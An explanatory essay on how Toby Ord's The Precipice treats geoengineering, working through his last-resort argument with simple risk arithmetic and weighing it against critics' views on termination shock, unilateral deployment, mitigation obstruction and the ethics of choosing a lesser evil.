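# Toby Ord on geoengineering as a safeguard and a new existential risk

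## What does Ord say about geoengineering in The Precipice?

Geoengineering is deliberate large-scale intervention in the Earth's climate to limit warming or its effects. The philosopher Toby Ord gives it very little space in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about the risks that could destroy humanity's future. He allows for both its supporters' view that it could be an emergency measure against extreme climate change and its critics' view that it is a new way to damage the planet.

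Ord was at Oxford University, specialising in ethics, when he wrote the book. He had earlier worked on global health and poverty and helped to start effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can. He says he turned to the long-term future reluctantly. The book is about existential risk, which he defines as risk that threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This includes human extinction, a worldwide collapse of civilisation with no possibility of recovery, and a dystopia that nobody could ever escape. A new dark age that ended after some centuries would not qualify, however terrible it was. Global catastrophic risk is a wider class that covers severe worldwide harm, whether or not humanity recovers, and it includes most of what people fear from climate change.

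### Removing carbon and dimming the sun

The Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) sorts the techniques into two families. Carbon dioxide removal treats the cause of warming by taking the gas out of the air or the ocean and storing it. Solar geoengineering, also called solar radiation management, cools the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back to space, without removing carbon dioxide. Its most studied form is stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft would spread fine reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. Another proposal is to brighten clouds lower in the atmosphere.

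The two families differ greatly in speed. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, it threw some 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the atmosphere. Large parts of the Earth cooled by almost 1°F (about 0.5°C) over the following year, according to Discover's *A Geoengineered Future Is Downright Scary*. Aerosol injection would imitate that effect on purpose, while carbon dioxide removal is slower because it has to undo past emissions tonne by tonne.

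Aerosol injection and carbon dioxide removal also differ in cost. The book *Geoengineering: The Gamble* estimates that an efficient aerosol programme would cost less than tens of billions of dollars a year, even including the design of a new aircraft able to fly at 20 kilometres. Dozens of countries could afford that, since around 35 have military budgets of at least $5 billion. A participant in the online discussion *Climate change, geoengineering, and existential risk* called carbon dioxide removal "incredibly expensive" by comparison, and defended aerosol injection as insurance in case the climate reacts more strongly to greenhouse gases than models predict. The discussion also includes the fair objection that volcanic eruptions may not reliably predict all the effects of aerosol injection.

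Solar geoengineering attracts most of the worry, partly because it is fast and cheap and partly because it only masks the problem. Carbon dioxide would continue to acidify the oceans. Penn State's course page *Geoengineering* warns that the intervention would have to keep getting stronger if emissions continued. It would also have to last because, as John Halstead notes in *Climate Change & Longtermism*, carbon dioxide concentrations take hundreds of thousands of years to return to natural levels unless people remove the gas. A sudden stop would cause termination shock, the rapid warming that follows when the cooling ends while greenhouse gas levels are still high. The low price also makes unilateral deployment possible, meaning that one state or other actor could use the technology without the agreement of the rest. Neither fear applies with much force to carbon dioxide removal, because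 it works too slowly.

### Why Ord puts the climate risk at 1 in 1,000

Ord's best guess is that climate change has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the next century, compared with 1 in 6 for all sources combined. He explained the climate figure in an interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020).

Very little of that 1 in 1,000 estimate comes from a chain of events Ord can describe. He looked for a route from warming to extinction or irrecoverable collapse and did not find one. Ten degrees of warming would make some regions uninhabitable, at least outdoors, but coasts and high plateaus such as Tibet would suffer much less. He said that substantial habitable areas remain even in models that go up to about 20°C of warming. He added that such a world would be very bad, arguing only that civilisation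 could continue on a smaller habitable area, much as it could have arisen on a planet with less land.

Doubt about the models remains. People are changing the climate at a rate that may have no precedent in the Earth's history, and failing to find a fatal mechanism does not prove that none exists. Ord compares this to the case of nuclear weapons. They existed from 1945, but scientists did not think of nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, until 1982 and 1983. Ord thinks it would have been reasonable to fear in 1950 that nuclear war might end humanity, even without a good mechanism to point to.

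This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't support 1 in 1,000 over 1 in 300 or 1 in 10,000. Ord offers the figure as a best guess.

Ord had hoped to rule out the worst cases, such as a runaway greenhouse effect, in which the oceans evaporate and the Earth ends up like Venus. He found a good paper in *Nature* which concluded that no amount of carbon dioxide could cause this, but he was unwilling to rely on one paper alone. A related "moist greenhouse" effect, with perhaps 40°C of extra warming, was harder to rule out. He thinks neither will happen. The Earth has been much hotter before, which is some reassurance, but the record is unreliable, the continents were arranged differently, and the present speed of warming may be new.

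The less exotic cases are also alarming. According to leading Earth-system models that Wiblin and colleagues cite from the book, burning all the fossil fuels humanity is confident of reaching would cause 9 to 13°C of warming by 2300. The models assume these fuels contain about 5,000 gigatonnes of carbon. Methane locked in ice-like deposits under the sea floor contains a similar amount. Scientists expect any release of this methane to be slow, but Ord could find no firm upper limit on it.

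Climate sensitivity, the warming that results from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air, was also uncertain. In 2020 the accepted range was 1.5 to 4.5°C, and scientists gave only a two-thirds chance that the true value lay inside it. If emissions cause between one and two doublings, that range implies warming of anywhere from 1.5°C (one doubling at 1.5°C) to 9°C (two doublings at 4.5°C each). Ord pointed out that a policy to hold warming to 3°C usually aims for a median of 3°C, so warming could still reach 5°C.

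In a conversation with Andy Fitch, Ord said that nobody can be more than about 99% sure that humanity would survive a very severe warming event. This is consistent with his overall estimate of 1 in 1,000 because the 99% applies only if very severe warming happens. If the chance of catastrophe in that case is at least 1 in 100, and the overall chance is 1 in 1,000, then the probability of very severe warming is at most about 1 in 10. On this reading, almost all of Ord's climate risk comes from an unlikely set of futures in which the risk is many times higher than 1 in 1,000.

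Ord told Fitch that climate change is a greater danger as a "risk factor" than as a direct cause of catastrophe, which implies an indirect contribution above 0.1%. In his view, a century of climate stress, with governments quarrelling over who must do what, would leave the world less able to cope with other threats.

### The endnote and the recommendation

Ord explains his reasoning about geoengineering in endnote 92 to chapter 4, which covers climate change. He argues that geoengineering as a last resort could lower total existential risk even if it is more dangerous than climate change itself, because humanity would use it only if warming turned out much worse than expected. He adds that a similar strategy may suit other existential risks.

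With the words "even if", Ord allows that geoengineering might be the greater danger, without asserting that it is, and argues that this possibility would not settle the matter. He does not describe in the note how a geoengineering catastrophe would come about. Other writers most often raise the dangers of termination shock and unilateral deployment, but neither is in the endnote or in the book's list of recommendations.

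Appendix F of *The Precipice* lists about fifty proposals for policy and research. Eight concern the climate, including one to "Fund research into safe geoengineering technologies and geoengineering governance." Ord gives no reasons alongside the entry, so his reasoning has to be inferred. He asks for research, not deployment, and the word "safe" suggests that he did not consider the existing proposals safe already. He presumably includes governance because even a technique that worked perfectly would leave open who may use it, how strongly, and who decides when to stop.

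The neighbouring entries help to place it. Ord also wants governments to fund research and development in clean energy, and he wanted the United States to rejoin the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty on limiting warming. So he does not offer geoengineering as a replacement for cutting emissions. The other five climate entries all call for better knowledge of the extremes:

- whether a runaway or moist greenhouse effect is possible
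- how permafrost and undersea methane will respond to warming
- how clouds will respond
- how high climate sensitivity might be
- what warming of 5 to 20°C would do to civilisation

That emphasis fits the endnote, because people who mean to keep a technique for the worst case need a way to tell when that case has arrived.

Ord shows the same wariness elsewhere in the appendix, where he recommends research into deflecting large asteroids and comets but suggests restricting it to methods that nobody could turn into a weapon. He proposes no such limit for geoengineering, and his one line on the subject cannot settle disputes researchers would soon face, such as whether outdoor experiments are acceptable or whether governance should include a power to ban use altogether.

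### Is extreme warming still as likely?

Ord now considers the climate risk lower than he did in the book. In the lecture *The Precipice Revisited* (2024) he gave two reasons. The world is heading somewhere between the two lowest of the original four standard emissions pathways, rather than along the worst, RCP 8.5, from which many of the direst predictions came. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses the science, has also narrowed the likely range of climate sensitivity to 2.5 to 4°C, with a 95% chance that it is below 5°C. Ord says that human action reduced the first danger, while the second was always smaller than people had feared. He gave no new probability to replace 1 in 1,000, and he did not return to geoengineering when he discussed the climate.

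Halstead goes much further in a report he was writing in 2022, which examines climate change from the same long-term point of view as Ord's book. He built several models of the risk that the direct effects of warming cause human extinction, and struggled to get the answer above 1 in 100,000 over all time. His best guess for the indirect risk of existential catastrophe, chiefly through war between great powers, is about 1 in 100,000, and he struggles to get it above 1 in 1,000. The low end of Ord's estimate of indirect risk is therefore roughly the high end of Halstead's.

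Part of the gap comes from the 5 trillion tonnes of carbon assumed in the 9 to 13°C that Ord reports. Halstead objects that much of this is coal that nobody could extract, and puts recoverable fossil fuels at 1 to 3 trillion tonnes. Burning all the recoverable fuel would most likely bring 7°C of warming, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.5°C, but he doubts that anyone will. On current policy he expects about 2.7°C, and he puts the chance of 6°C, once above 10%, at well below 1%. He also finds the distant past more reassuring than Ord does. Global temperatures have been more than 17°C higher several times without runaway warming that killed all life, and for the last 145 million years hot periods have not coincided with ecological disaster.

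Halstead has the stronger case on the amount of carbon, and Ord's own revision moves in the same direction. Their remaining disagreement is harder to resolve because they are estimating somewhat different things. Halstead's figure for the direct risk covers only extinction, while Ord's covers every kind of existential catastrophe. More importantly, Halstead models effects that scientists know about, whereas most of Ord's 1 in 1,000 is an allowance for effects that they don't. A low estimate from a model can weaken doubts about models by showing that the climate will probably stay closer to conditions that scientists understand, but it can't remove those doubts. Halstead concedes that there may be undiscovered damaging tipping points, and he warns that his figure for the indirect risk rests on almost no literature.

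Some models discussed in Halstead's report suggest that if carbon dioxide passed 1,200 parts per million, up from 415 when he wrote, changes in cloud cover could add 8°C of warming within years or decades, on top of the 5°C that would already have occurred. Halstead thinks it plausible that hundreds of millions of people would die. Emissions cuts and carbon dioxide removal would be too slow to counter this, and solar geoengineering is the only proposal that comes close to being fast enough. But Halstead now finds it difficult to construct any plausible path to 1,200 parts per million.

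## Can holding a dangerous fix in reserve lower total risk?

A dangerous technique can lower total risk if people use it only when going without it would be more dangerous. In endnote 92, Ord says that keeping geoengineering for the worst case would give humanity "a second roll of the dice". He illustrates this with a numerical example and adds that people should wait until using geoengineering is clearly less dangerous than going without it.

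The idea of geoengineering as a last resort is older than Ord's book. In *Picking Our Poison* (2022), the philosopher Christopher Freiman cites a 2009 report by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, which described solar geoengineering as a potentially useful short-term backup if temperatures had to fall quickly. He also cites a *Foreign Affairs* article, also from 2009, with "last resort" in its title. Ord's note extends the idea to existential risk.

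### The arithmetic of a last resort

Three quantities are enough to put the reasoning in general form:

- *p* is the chance of extreme warming.
- *c* is the chance that extreme warming causes an existential catastrophe if nobody does anything about it.
- *g* is the existential risk once people use geoengineering, assuming it cools the planet as planned.

Suppose, for simplicity, that only extreme warming threatens an existential catastrophe. Never deploying geoengineering then carries a risk of *pc*. Deploying it now carries a risk of *g*, however much the climate would have warmed. Deploying it only as a last resort carries a risk of *pg*, because it is used only if warming is extreme, which is unlikely.

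Last-resort deployment is therefore safer than never deploying whenever *g* is below *c*. Deploying now is safer than never deploying only if *g* is below *pc*, which is a much stricter condition when *p* is small. If *g* lies between *pc* and *c*, geoengineering is more dangerous than climate change as a whole but still worth holding in reserve.

The numbers below are illustrative and are not Ord's. They are based on a 1% chance of extreme warming (*p*), a 20% chance that it causes an existential catastrophe (*c*) and a 2% risk from geoengineering (*g*).

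| Strategy | Existential risk | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Never deploy | *pc* | 0.2% |
| Deploy now | *g* | 2% |
| Deploy as a last resort | *pg* | 0.02% |

Deploying now would multiply the risk by ten, while keeping the same technique in reserve would cut it by nine-tenths. In this model, last-resort deployment carries less risk than immediate deployment for any value of *g*, but only because the model includes no downside to waiting.

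The case for holding geoengineering in reserve also depends on how the climate risk divides between *p* and *c*. Ord's estimate of about 1 in 1,000 is consistent with a 10% chance of extreme warming that carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, in which case geoengineering would be worth holding only if its own risk were below 1%. It is also consistent with a 1% chance of extreme warming that carries a 10% risk, in which case even a technique with a 5% risk would help. The argument is strongest when most of the climate risk comes from warming that is unlikely but very dangerous.

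Legal Planet's *Comparing the Risks of Climate Change and Geoengineering* (2023) criticises comparisons that assume nobody could cut emissions further or adapt to climate change. In a real emergency people would do both, so *g* should be compared with the risk that remains after those efforts. That risk is smaller than *c*, so geoengineering has to be correspondingly safer to be worth using.

### How the gain can disappear

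The calculation assumes that people recognise the emergency in time, that the technique works when they first need it, and that nobody uses it before then.

Suppose instead that there is some chance, *u*, that someone uses geoengineering when warming is not extreme. The total risk becomes *pg* + (1 − *p*)*ug*, and the gain over never deploying vanishes when

*u* = *p*(*c* − *g*) / (*g*(1 − *p*))

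In the example, the strategy would break even if the chance of mistaken use were about 9%. Adding the 1% chance of a real emergency makes the total chance of use about 10%, so at the break-even point nine uses in ten would be mistakes.

That limit seems generous, but it depends heavily on the other numbers. If *g* were 10% instead of 2%, the world could tolerate only about a 1% chance of mistaken use. If *g* stayed at 2% but *p* fell to 0.1%, the limit would be about 0.9%. Good climate news, like the news Ord reported in 2024, therefore makes restraint more important. A lower chance of extreme warming leaves less for the reserve to prevent, while the chance of misuse may be as high as before.

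There are reasons to think that *u* is not negligible. Legal Planet warns that people steeped in climate science may assume governments would use solar geoengineering only to reduce climate risk, while security experts see it as a "hybrid, dual-use security technology". A government might use it to mask just enough warming to justify exploiting its fossil fuels for geopolitical reasons, and would then have no reason to wait for an emergency.

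People might deploy a backup too late, or it might fail when they first try it. Suppose this leaves the world without a working response in half of all cases of extreme warming. The average risk in an emergency is then 11%, halfway between 2% and 20%, and the total risk is 0.11%. This is much worse than the 0.02% with a reliable backup but still better than the 0.2% with none. The benefit is smaller, so other problems could more easily cancel it.

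The reliability of aerosol injection is hard to establish in advance. In *The case for delaying solar geoengineering research*, Halstead reports that computer models show it removing many of the harms of warming without serious side effects, if people do it in a certain way and in certain climatic conditions, but he calls the models limited and crude. Researchers would learn more from a large outdoor trial, but one large enough to test the effect on the global climate would already be a form of deployment. Freiman cites a proposal by David Keith and Douglas MacMartin for a temporary, moderate programme that people would adjust as they learned. This might make the technique more reliable, but it would mean accepting some of its risk before any emergency.

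The reserve could also have benefits that the formula omits. *Geoengineering to reduce global catastrophic risk?* suggests that people might equip the same infrastructure to warm the planet quickly if a nuclear winter, a large volcanic eruption or a small asteroid impact cooled it dangerously. This is speculative, and it would require equipment already in place, which would also make it easier to deploy geoengineering at short notice for a bad reason.

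### Would a backup weaken emission cuts?

Mitigation obstruction happens when people do less to cut emissions because a technical fix seems available. In the model, it raises *p*, the chance of extreme warming. With the example's numbers, *p* would have to rise from 1% to 10% to cancel the reduction in risk, since a 10% chance of facing a 2% risk equals the original risk of 0.2%.

A tenfold increase would be a very large effect, but that margin depends on a backup that always works. If the backup fails half the time, as in the earlier variation, the gain disappears once *p* reaches just 1.8%. Mistaken use reduces the margin further. Even with a perfectly reliable technique, if obstruction raised *p* to 5%, the tolerable chance of mistaken use would fall from about 9% to about 5%. The model also counts only existential risk, so it leaves out the suffering that extra warming would cause without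 threatening humanity's long-term future.

The worry is common. The Carnegie Endowment paper warns that geoengineering could undermine urgent changes to society. In *Geoengineering: The Gamble*, the economist Gernot Wagner uses the term "green moral hazard" for the general pattern in which the possibility of a quick technical fix removes the incentive to deal with deeper environmental problems. He notes that the same complaint could be made even about a comprehensive carbon price, which "merely" lowers emissions.

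One reply to the worry about complacency is that any partial remedy may make people complacent, including subsidies for electric cars, yet environmental policy has plainly done more good than harm. This comparison is weak because an electric car lowers emissions even if its owner then loses interest in the climate, whereas solar geoengineering doesn't lower emissions at all.

A better reply questions the term "moral hazard". In insurance, the hazard arises because one party takes the risk and another pays for the damage. A society that develops geoengineering takes the risk and suffers any damage itself. If it acts rationally, it may cut emissions somewhat less because it has another option, and still end up safer. Halstead accepts that the obstruction argument has to assume some irrationality, and he regards the amount as an open question. But people who emit now save the cost of cutting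 emissions, while people decades later have to live with the danger of the fix. The present generation could therefore do too little out of selfishness, without being irrational.

The prospect of geoengineering might even speed up emission cuts. Freiman cites work by Adam Millard-Ball, and by Adrien Fabre and Gernot Wagner, on how a country with little to fear from warming might agree to cut emissions so that a more vulnerable country does not start geoengineering on its own. Freiman thinks it is too early to say what effect the prospect of unilateral use would have. The threat also motivates other countries only if they believe that someone might carry it out, so in the model it lowers *p* only where *u* is already a real concern.

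Freiman considers another version of the worry, that researchers will advertise the benefits of geoengineering and understate its drawbacks. He finds this plausible, but replies that people with a stake in any climate policy do the same, and suspects that widespread scepticism about geoengineering would limit the effect. Nobody has a good estimate of how much obstruction to expect. A modest amount would not overturn Ord's argument if the backup were highly reliable, but it could if the backup were doubtful.

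### Halstead's case for delaying research

Ord recommends funding research into geoengineering. Halstead argues in *The case for delaying solar geoengineering research* that the research should wait until about the middle of the century. He had previously made a tentative case for research focused mainly on governance, but changed his mind.

Halstead argues that aerosol injection would affect the weather in most or all regions, and that people would blame it for droughts and storms whether or not it had caused them. Models could trace the causes only very imperfectly. All the major powers would therefore have to agree to the injection and keep agreeing for a long time. He thinks they would do so only once climate change was very bad everywhere, probably after 3 to 4°C of warming. His crucial case is Russia, which might gain farmland and access to the Arctic from moderate warming and so would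 have little reason to accept a scheme that took those gains away.

Even on the highest emissions path, 4°C of warming was at least 50 years off when Halstead wrote, so the earliest likely use of geoengineering would be around 2070. Starting serious research in mid-century would leave at least 20 years to work out the technical details and a system of governance. He thinks that is enough, because people could probably adapt existing technology and already know a good deal about governing other shared goods.

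Halstead sees two drawbacks to starting earlier: mitigation obstruction and the chance that researchers discover something dangerous. Keith has discussed a type of nanoparticle that could stay in the atmosphere much longer than ordinary aerosols and might bring on an ice age if people released it for long enough. Halstead doubts that this could work as a doomsday weapon, but he worries about methods that nobody has thought of yet. He links this worry to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future discovery could devastate civilisation by default.

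A critic replied that governance tends to improve only after a need arises, as when the League of Nations followed the First World War. The critic added that developing the technology could prompt countries to build better institutions. Halstead answered that he was claiming the world does not need 50 years of preparation, and that he does not expect governance to improve on its own. He accepted that the technology would create incentives to govern it, but did not see why that counted against his argument.

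The timetable still looks reasonable for gradual warming. The Carnegie Endowment paper reported in 2025 that warming had passed 1.5°C for several consecutive months, still far below 3 or 4°C, and the world has moved away from the highest emissions path, which Halstead used for his dates. But Ord's argument concerns a climate that behaves much worse than expected, and such an emergency might come with less than 20 years' notice. Halstead considers one fast route, a massive release of undersea methane, and finds little evidence that it will happen in the next century. Another would be the abrupt loss of cloud cover, which he discusses elsewhere. Delay makes sense if such surprises are very unlikely, but they are also the main reason to want a last resort.

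His political argument has mixed implications for the model. If nobody can deploy without the consent of every major power, mistaken use is unlikely and *u* is small. But needing that consent could also delay deployment in a real emergency, when months or years might matter.

Research also draws attention to aerosol injection. Some people who work on existential risk fear that public discussion will alert decision-makers who had never considered it, and that some of them will then try to build the capability. Halstead compares this with biology, where many researchers avoid mentioning even published papers on making pathogens more dangerous. But the same discussion could lead to an international agreement on use. The basic idea has been public for many years, as the Royal Society's report shows, so silence now would do little to hide it and could delay the rules that might keep *u* low. The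 case for discretion is stronger for new and more dangerous techniques, such as Keith's nanoparticle.

### Gardiner's moral objection

All of this assumes that people should use geoengineering if it is less dangerous than the alternative. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner disputes that in *A Perfect Moral Storm* (2011). He argues that even if people had to choose between geoengineering and a more harmful climate catastrophe, choosing geoengineering could still be wrong. Freiman defends the opposite view, that people ought to geoengineer if they face that choice, but does not say that they face it now.

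Part of the dispute is whether geoengineering could be "unthinkable", an option that decent people refuse even to consider. Freiman replies that nobody can judge this without knowing the risk of *not* geoengineering. The mere possibility of unforeseen long-term harm cannot rule it out, since climate change threatens such harm too.

Gardiner also suggests that choosing a lesser evil can leave a moral stain on people whose own failures forced the choice. Freiman quotes the philosopher Christopher Preston, who responds that the stain is already there because it comes from the failure to cut emissions. Geoengineering might then be a serious attempt to make amends. Freiman adds that the people who prepare the backup need not share the blame, since they may have campaigned for emission cuts while foreseeing that they would not persuade enough others.

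Another difficulty is that geoengineering could move harm from one group of people to another. Freiman draws on an example from the philosopher Eric Mack, in which someone who would otherwise freeze to death may break into an empty cabin but owes the owner compensation. On that view, geoengineering could be permissible in an emergency if those who benefit compensate those it harms. The comparison works well for a flood or a failed harvest, but not for an existential catastrophe, which might leave nobody to pay or receive compensation.

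Freiman's argument is more convincing about the emergency itself. If the choice is between a 20% and a 2% risk of losing humanity's future, accepting the larger risk to avoid moral stain seems indefensible. Gardiner's concern matters more in the decades beforehand, when people can still avoid the choice by cutting emissions. Comparing *pg* with *pc* gives the total risk under each strategy but leaves out who created the danger and who must bear it.

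### Other drastic backup plans

Michael Aird, a researcher interested in existential risk, thought endnote 92 gave an example of a broader strategy, which he called "Developing, but not deploying, drastic backup plans". He also suggested the names "Drastic Plan Bs" and "Preparing saving throws". In role-playing games, a saving throw is a last roll of the dice to avoid disaster. He wanted someone to name the approach and explore its general advantages and drawbacks.

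Aird made the suggestion in an online discussion of directed panspermia, the deliberate spreading of life to other worlds. Another participant had asked whether humanity should prepare to send out microbes but launch them only if its destruction seemed close, so that intelligent life might evolve again elsewhere. Aird much preferred this to launching as soon as possible. But he was unsure whether panspermia would do more good than harm, and doubted it should be a high priority.

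His doubts point to conditions that are easy to miss with geoengineering. The backup has to protect the thing at risk, and microbes on a distant moon would not save humanity. Panspermia would also be almost impossible to reverse, and might fill other worlds with suffering. Preparing any backup takes money and effort that people could spend on preventing the catastrophe. The model leaves out this trade-off, though it may be small for aerosol injection, which is cheap by the standards of climate policy.

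## Could solar geoengineering itself cause a global catastrophe?

A small solar geoengineering programme probably could not cause a global catastrophe, but a large one could make another disaster much worse. If people used aerosols to offset several degrees of warming and a war or pandemic then stopped the injections, the survivors would face very rapid warming as well. In the formulas for a last resort, this danger is part of *g*, the existential risk of using geoengineering. The arguments that follow come from other writers, not from Ord.

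### How termination shock works

Aerosol particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, while carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, as the economists Hartzmark and Shue explain in *The Geoengineering Put* (2026). An injection programme therefore has to keep replacing its particles. If it stops, the sunlight it was reflecting reaches the ground again, and the planet warms towards the temperature it would have reached without the programme.

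Parker and Irvine (2018) report in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* that if geoengineering stopped, about 92% of the particles would still be aloft after a month and half after eight months. Temperatures would respond even more slowly because the oceans take so long to warm. In simulations of a sudden change in the Earth's energy balance, about a quarter of the eventual warming arrives within a year, half within a decade and three-quarters within a century.

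The harm therefore depends on how much warming the programme was masking. The table applies the figure of one half per decade to three cases. The last column gives the time people would need to wind the programme down safely if they limited the extra warming to 0.2°C per decade.

| Warming masked | Extra warming in the first decade after a sudden stop | Time for a safe phase-out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3°C | 0.15°C | 15 years |
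| 1°C | 0.5°C | 50 years |
| 3°C | 1.5°C | 150 years |

Stopping the smallest programme would hardly be a shock. Stopping the 1°C programme would add warming at about the fastest rate that models project for RCP 8.5, the worst of the standard emissions paths. Stopping the 3°C programme would add warming three times as fast, and any warming from new emissions would be in addition to this.

*Counter-Geoengineering* (de Bolle and Kolemen, 2024) cites a 2007 estimate by Damon Matthews and Ken Caldeira that if solar geoengineering suddenly failed, the planet could warm up to 20 times as fast as it was warming in 2007. The upper figure applies to a world with a lot of carbon dioxide in the air. De Bolle and Kolemen add that land and surface waters would store extra carbon while the planet was artificially cool and release some of it once the cooling ended.

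Parker and Irvine conclude that a termination shock requires a large amount of cooling, a sudden stop, and an interruption lasting many months. They reject the common claim that a programme could never be stopped once started. They estimate that about 0.4°C of cooling could be switched off overnight without adding more than 0.2°C of warming per decade. But a programme masking 3°C of warming would have to be scaled down gradually over a century and a half.

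### Tang and Kemp's four routes to catastrophe

In *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* (2021), Aaron Tang and Luke Kemp made what they believe was the first comprehensive attempt to work out how aerosol injection could add to global catastrophic risk. They reviewed the research on its dangers and mapped how factors such as the amount of aerosol and the degree of international cooperation affect one another. They looked for outcomes that are plausible given what scientists know, but did not estimate their probability. In the book version, they call a risk globally catastrophic if it could plausibly kill 10 to 25% of the world's population and disrupt at least one critical global system.

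They describe four routes:

- Direct ecological harm, such as weaker monsoon rains, or damage to the ozone layer from a badly chosen particle. They found no known effect that comes close to a global catastrophe, but they do not rule out an undiscovered tipping point.
- Interaction with other disasters, including nuclear war, pandemics, volcanic eruptions and solar storms.
- Systemic risk, in which modest strains spread through connected systems. A small change in the yield of a staple crop, for example, can cause a large jump in prices and then violence. The effects they found look modest, though the evidence is thin.
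- Latent risk, which lies dormant until a society is already in trouble. Termination shock is the main example.

Tang and Kemp think it unlikely that aerosol injection would set off another global disaster, unless it led to war between great powers. They rank latent risk highest: once injection was masking a lot of warming, almost any disaster big enough to halt it for years would release that warming. Geoengineering would make the likely climate outcomes milder but some unlikely ones far worse, which is a problem for anyone who wants it as protection against the worst case.

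In 2013, Seth Baum and colleagues called this combination a "double catastrophe". A war or pandemic destroys people's ability to keep injecting aerosols, the particles fall out of the atmosphere, and the survivors face rapid warming while their farms and governments are already failing. After a nuclear war, temperatures might fall and then rise, because smoke would add to the cooling from the aerosols and the masked warming would return once both had cleared. Parker and Irvine accept that a double catastrophe could conceivably turn a disaster into an extinction. This is the clearest of the routes discussed here from geoengineering to an existential catastrophe, because it could prevent a recovery that would otherwise have happened.

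Tang and Kemp consider a termination shock highly likely after a solar storm as strong as the Carrington Event of 1859, though they say nobody had studied the question. Such a storm could ground aircraft and damage satellites and power grids for months or even years. Published estimates of the chance of one in roughly a decade range from 0.46% to 20.3%. If flights resumed within a few months, there might still be time to restore the particles.

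### How likely is a sudden stop?

Parker and Irvine think the danger is much smaller than people assume, because so much would have to go wrong at once. Terrorists would have to disable a large share of the hundreds of aircraft at airfields around the world, although a cyberattack might reach them all simultaneously. Even then, others would have several months to repair the system or bring in spare aircraft.

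Money would rarely be the obstacle. Parker and Irvine assume a cost of $50 billion in the first year, above the highest estimate they knew of. World output would have to fall by more than 90% before that cost exceeded 1% of the remaining output of the 20 largest economies. For comparison, European output fell by 21% in the Second World War.

Governments could also choose to stop the programme, but Parker and Irvine doubt that many would choose to stop it suddenly, just as people who oppose a nuclear power station do not want it to melt down. If several countries could run the programme, its opponents would have to stop all of them. However, this might also leave poor countries unable to end the programme if the aerosols were harming them.

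Halstead (2018), in *Stratospheric aerosol injection research and existential risk*, also calls the risk of termination shock overstated. In an online discussion, he said that it would take an oddly specific disaster, one that kept planes and balloons grounded for months or stopped aerosol production for that long. He added that a disaster could interrupt fertiliser production in the same way, yet few people count that among the greatest risks. A severe solar storm is the best candidate for such a specific disaster. A nuclear war could also cause termination shock, through much broader damage, because it could destroy airfields, factories and governments together.

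Tang and Kemp reply that governments might not manage a restart even if they could afford one. During the Covid-19 pandemic, another 3 billion vaccine doses would have cost $18 billion to $120 billion and brought benefits of $17.4 trillion, but production remained too low. Parker and Irvine partly concede this. They cite the floods in New Orleans and the Fukushima nuclear accident as cases where people failed to protect vital systems, and they claim only that a resilient programme is possible, not that anyone would build one.

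Most of the disagreement comes from the kind of programme each side imagines. Parker and Irvine's optimism depends on a slow start, careful monitoring and spare equipment in several countries. Tang and Kemp expect governments to turn to geoengineering in an emergency, when the world is hot and divided and there is a lot of warming to mask.

Ord's last resort looks more like Tang and Kemp's case. People who wait for extreme warming would have to mask several degrees quickly, without the protection of a small dose and a gradual start. So *g* is probably higher for last-resort deployment than for a modest programme that starts early. This does not defeat Ord's argument, since the risk without geoengineering would also be very high by then, but the safety of a small programme is weak evidence that last-resort deployment would be safe.

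Ted Nordhaus, a former supporter of geoengineering research, now believes that termination shock is the most likely path to a climate catastrophe, and perhaps the only one. He argues in *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering*, published in the Breakthrough Journal, that people can adapt to ordinary warming because it is slow, but that suddenly stopping geoengineering would cause the same warming within a few years. He also doubts that any clear threshold marks a climate emergency, and expects politicians to use the technology in a "fake emergency" before a real one. His confidence about adaptation is based on the warming so far, which is weak evidence about the extreme cases that worry Ord.

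### What if the risk of stopping were 0.5% a year?

Hartzmark and Shue put termination risk into an economic model in November 2026. They compare geoengineering to a put option, a financial contract that limits how much its owner can lose. In return, the world builds up "ecological debt", the gap between the actual temperature and what it would be without the aerosols. They treat a termination shock as a default on that debt.

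Their main case assumes a 0.5% chance each year that the programme stops for good, or about 22% over 50 years and 39% over a century. They also assume that a stop would permanently reduce productivity, by 12.5% if carbon dioxide has reached 800 parts per million, in addition to the damage from the warming itself. Even so, people are better off on average with geoengineering than without it. The result can reverse if a stop is very likely and would do serious harm even at moderate levels of carbon dioxide.

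The model also suggests that even before anyone uses geoengineering, the prospect of it raises the present value of fossil fuel companies by 6.5% and lowers the estimated social cost of each tonne of carbon by about 3.4%. Later, as the debt grows, the risk of a sudden stop makes the same companies a dangerous investment.

Carbon dioxide removal could make it safe to stop geoengineering, but using geoengineering delays research into removal until carbon dioxide reaches 706 parts per million. Even a breakthrough in removal would not guarantee this, because removal capacity is limited and cheap removal lowers the carbon price, which encourages new emissions.

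This is useful evidence about ordinary economic welfare, but it does not settle whether there is an existential risk, because a 12.5% loss of productivity is far milder than a double catastrophe. Hartzmark and Shue regard their assumptions about termination as pessimistic, but Tang and Kemp cite one model's estimate of a 0.9% annual chance of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Such estimates are few and vary widely, but if this one is even roughly right, 0.5% is not especially cautious for a programme that has to last for decades.

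### Could one country start on its own?

By Hartzmark and Shue's figures, dealing with climate change by other means would cost at least 50 times as much as a full-scale aerosol programme. When geoengineering is this cheap, whichever country wants the coolest planet can set the temperature for everyone. The economist Martin Weitzman called this a "free driver" problem, in contrast to the free-rider problem with cutting emissions, where some enjoy the benefit and leave the cost to others. If three countries wanted 0.5°C, 1°C and 2°C of cooling, all three would get 2°C unless the first two found a way to resist.

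The unilateralist's curse, a term from Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, arises from honest mistakes, whereas the free driver may understand its own interests perfectly well. When any one of several actors can take a step that affects everybody, whoever is most optimistic about it decides, and the most optimistic judgement is often wrong.

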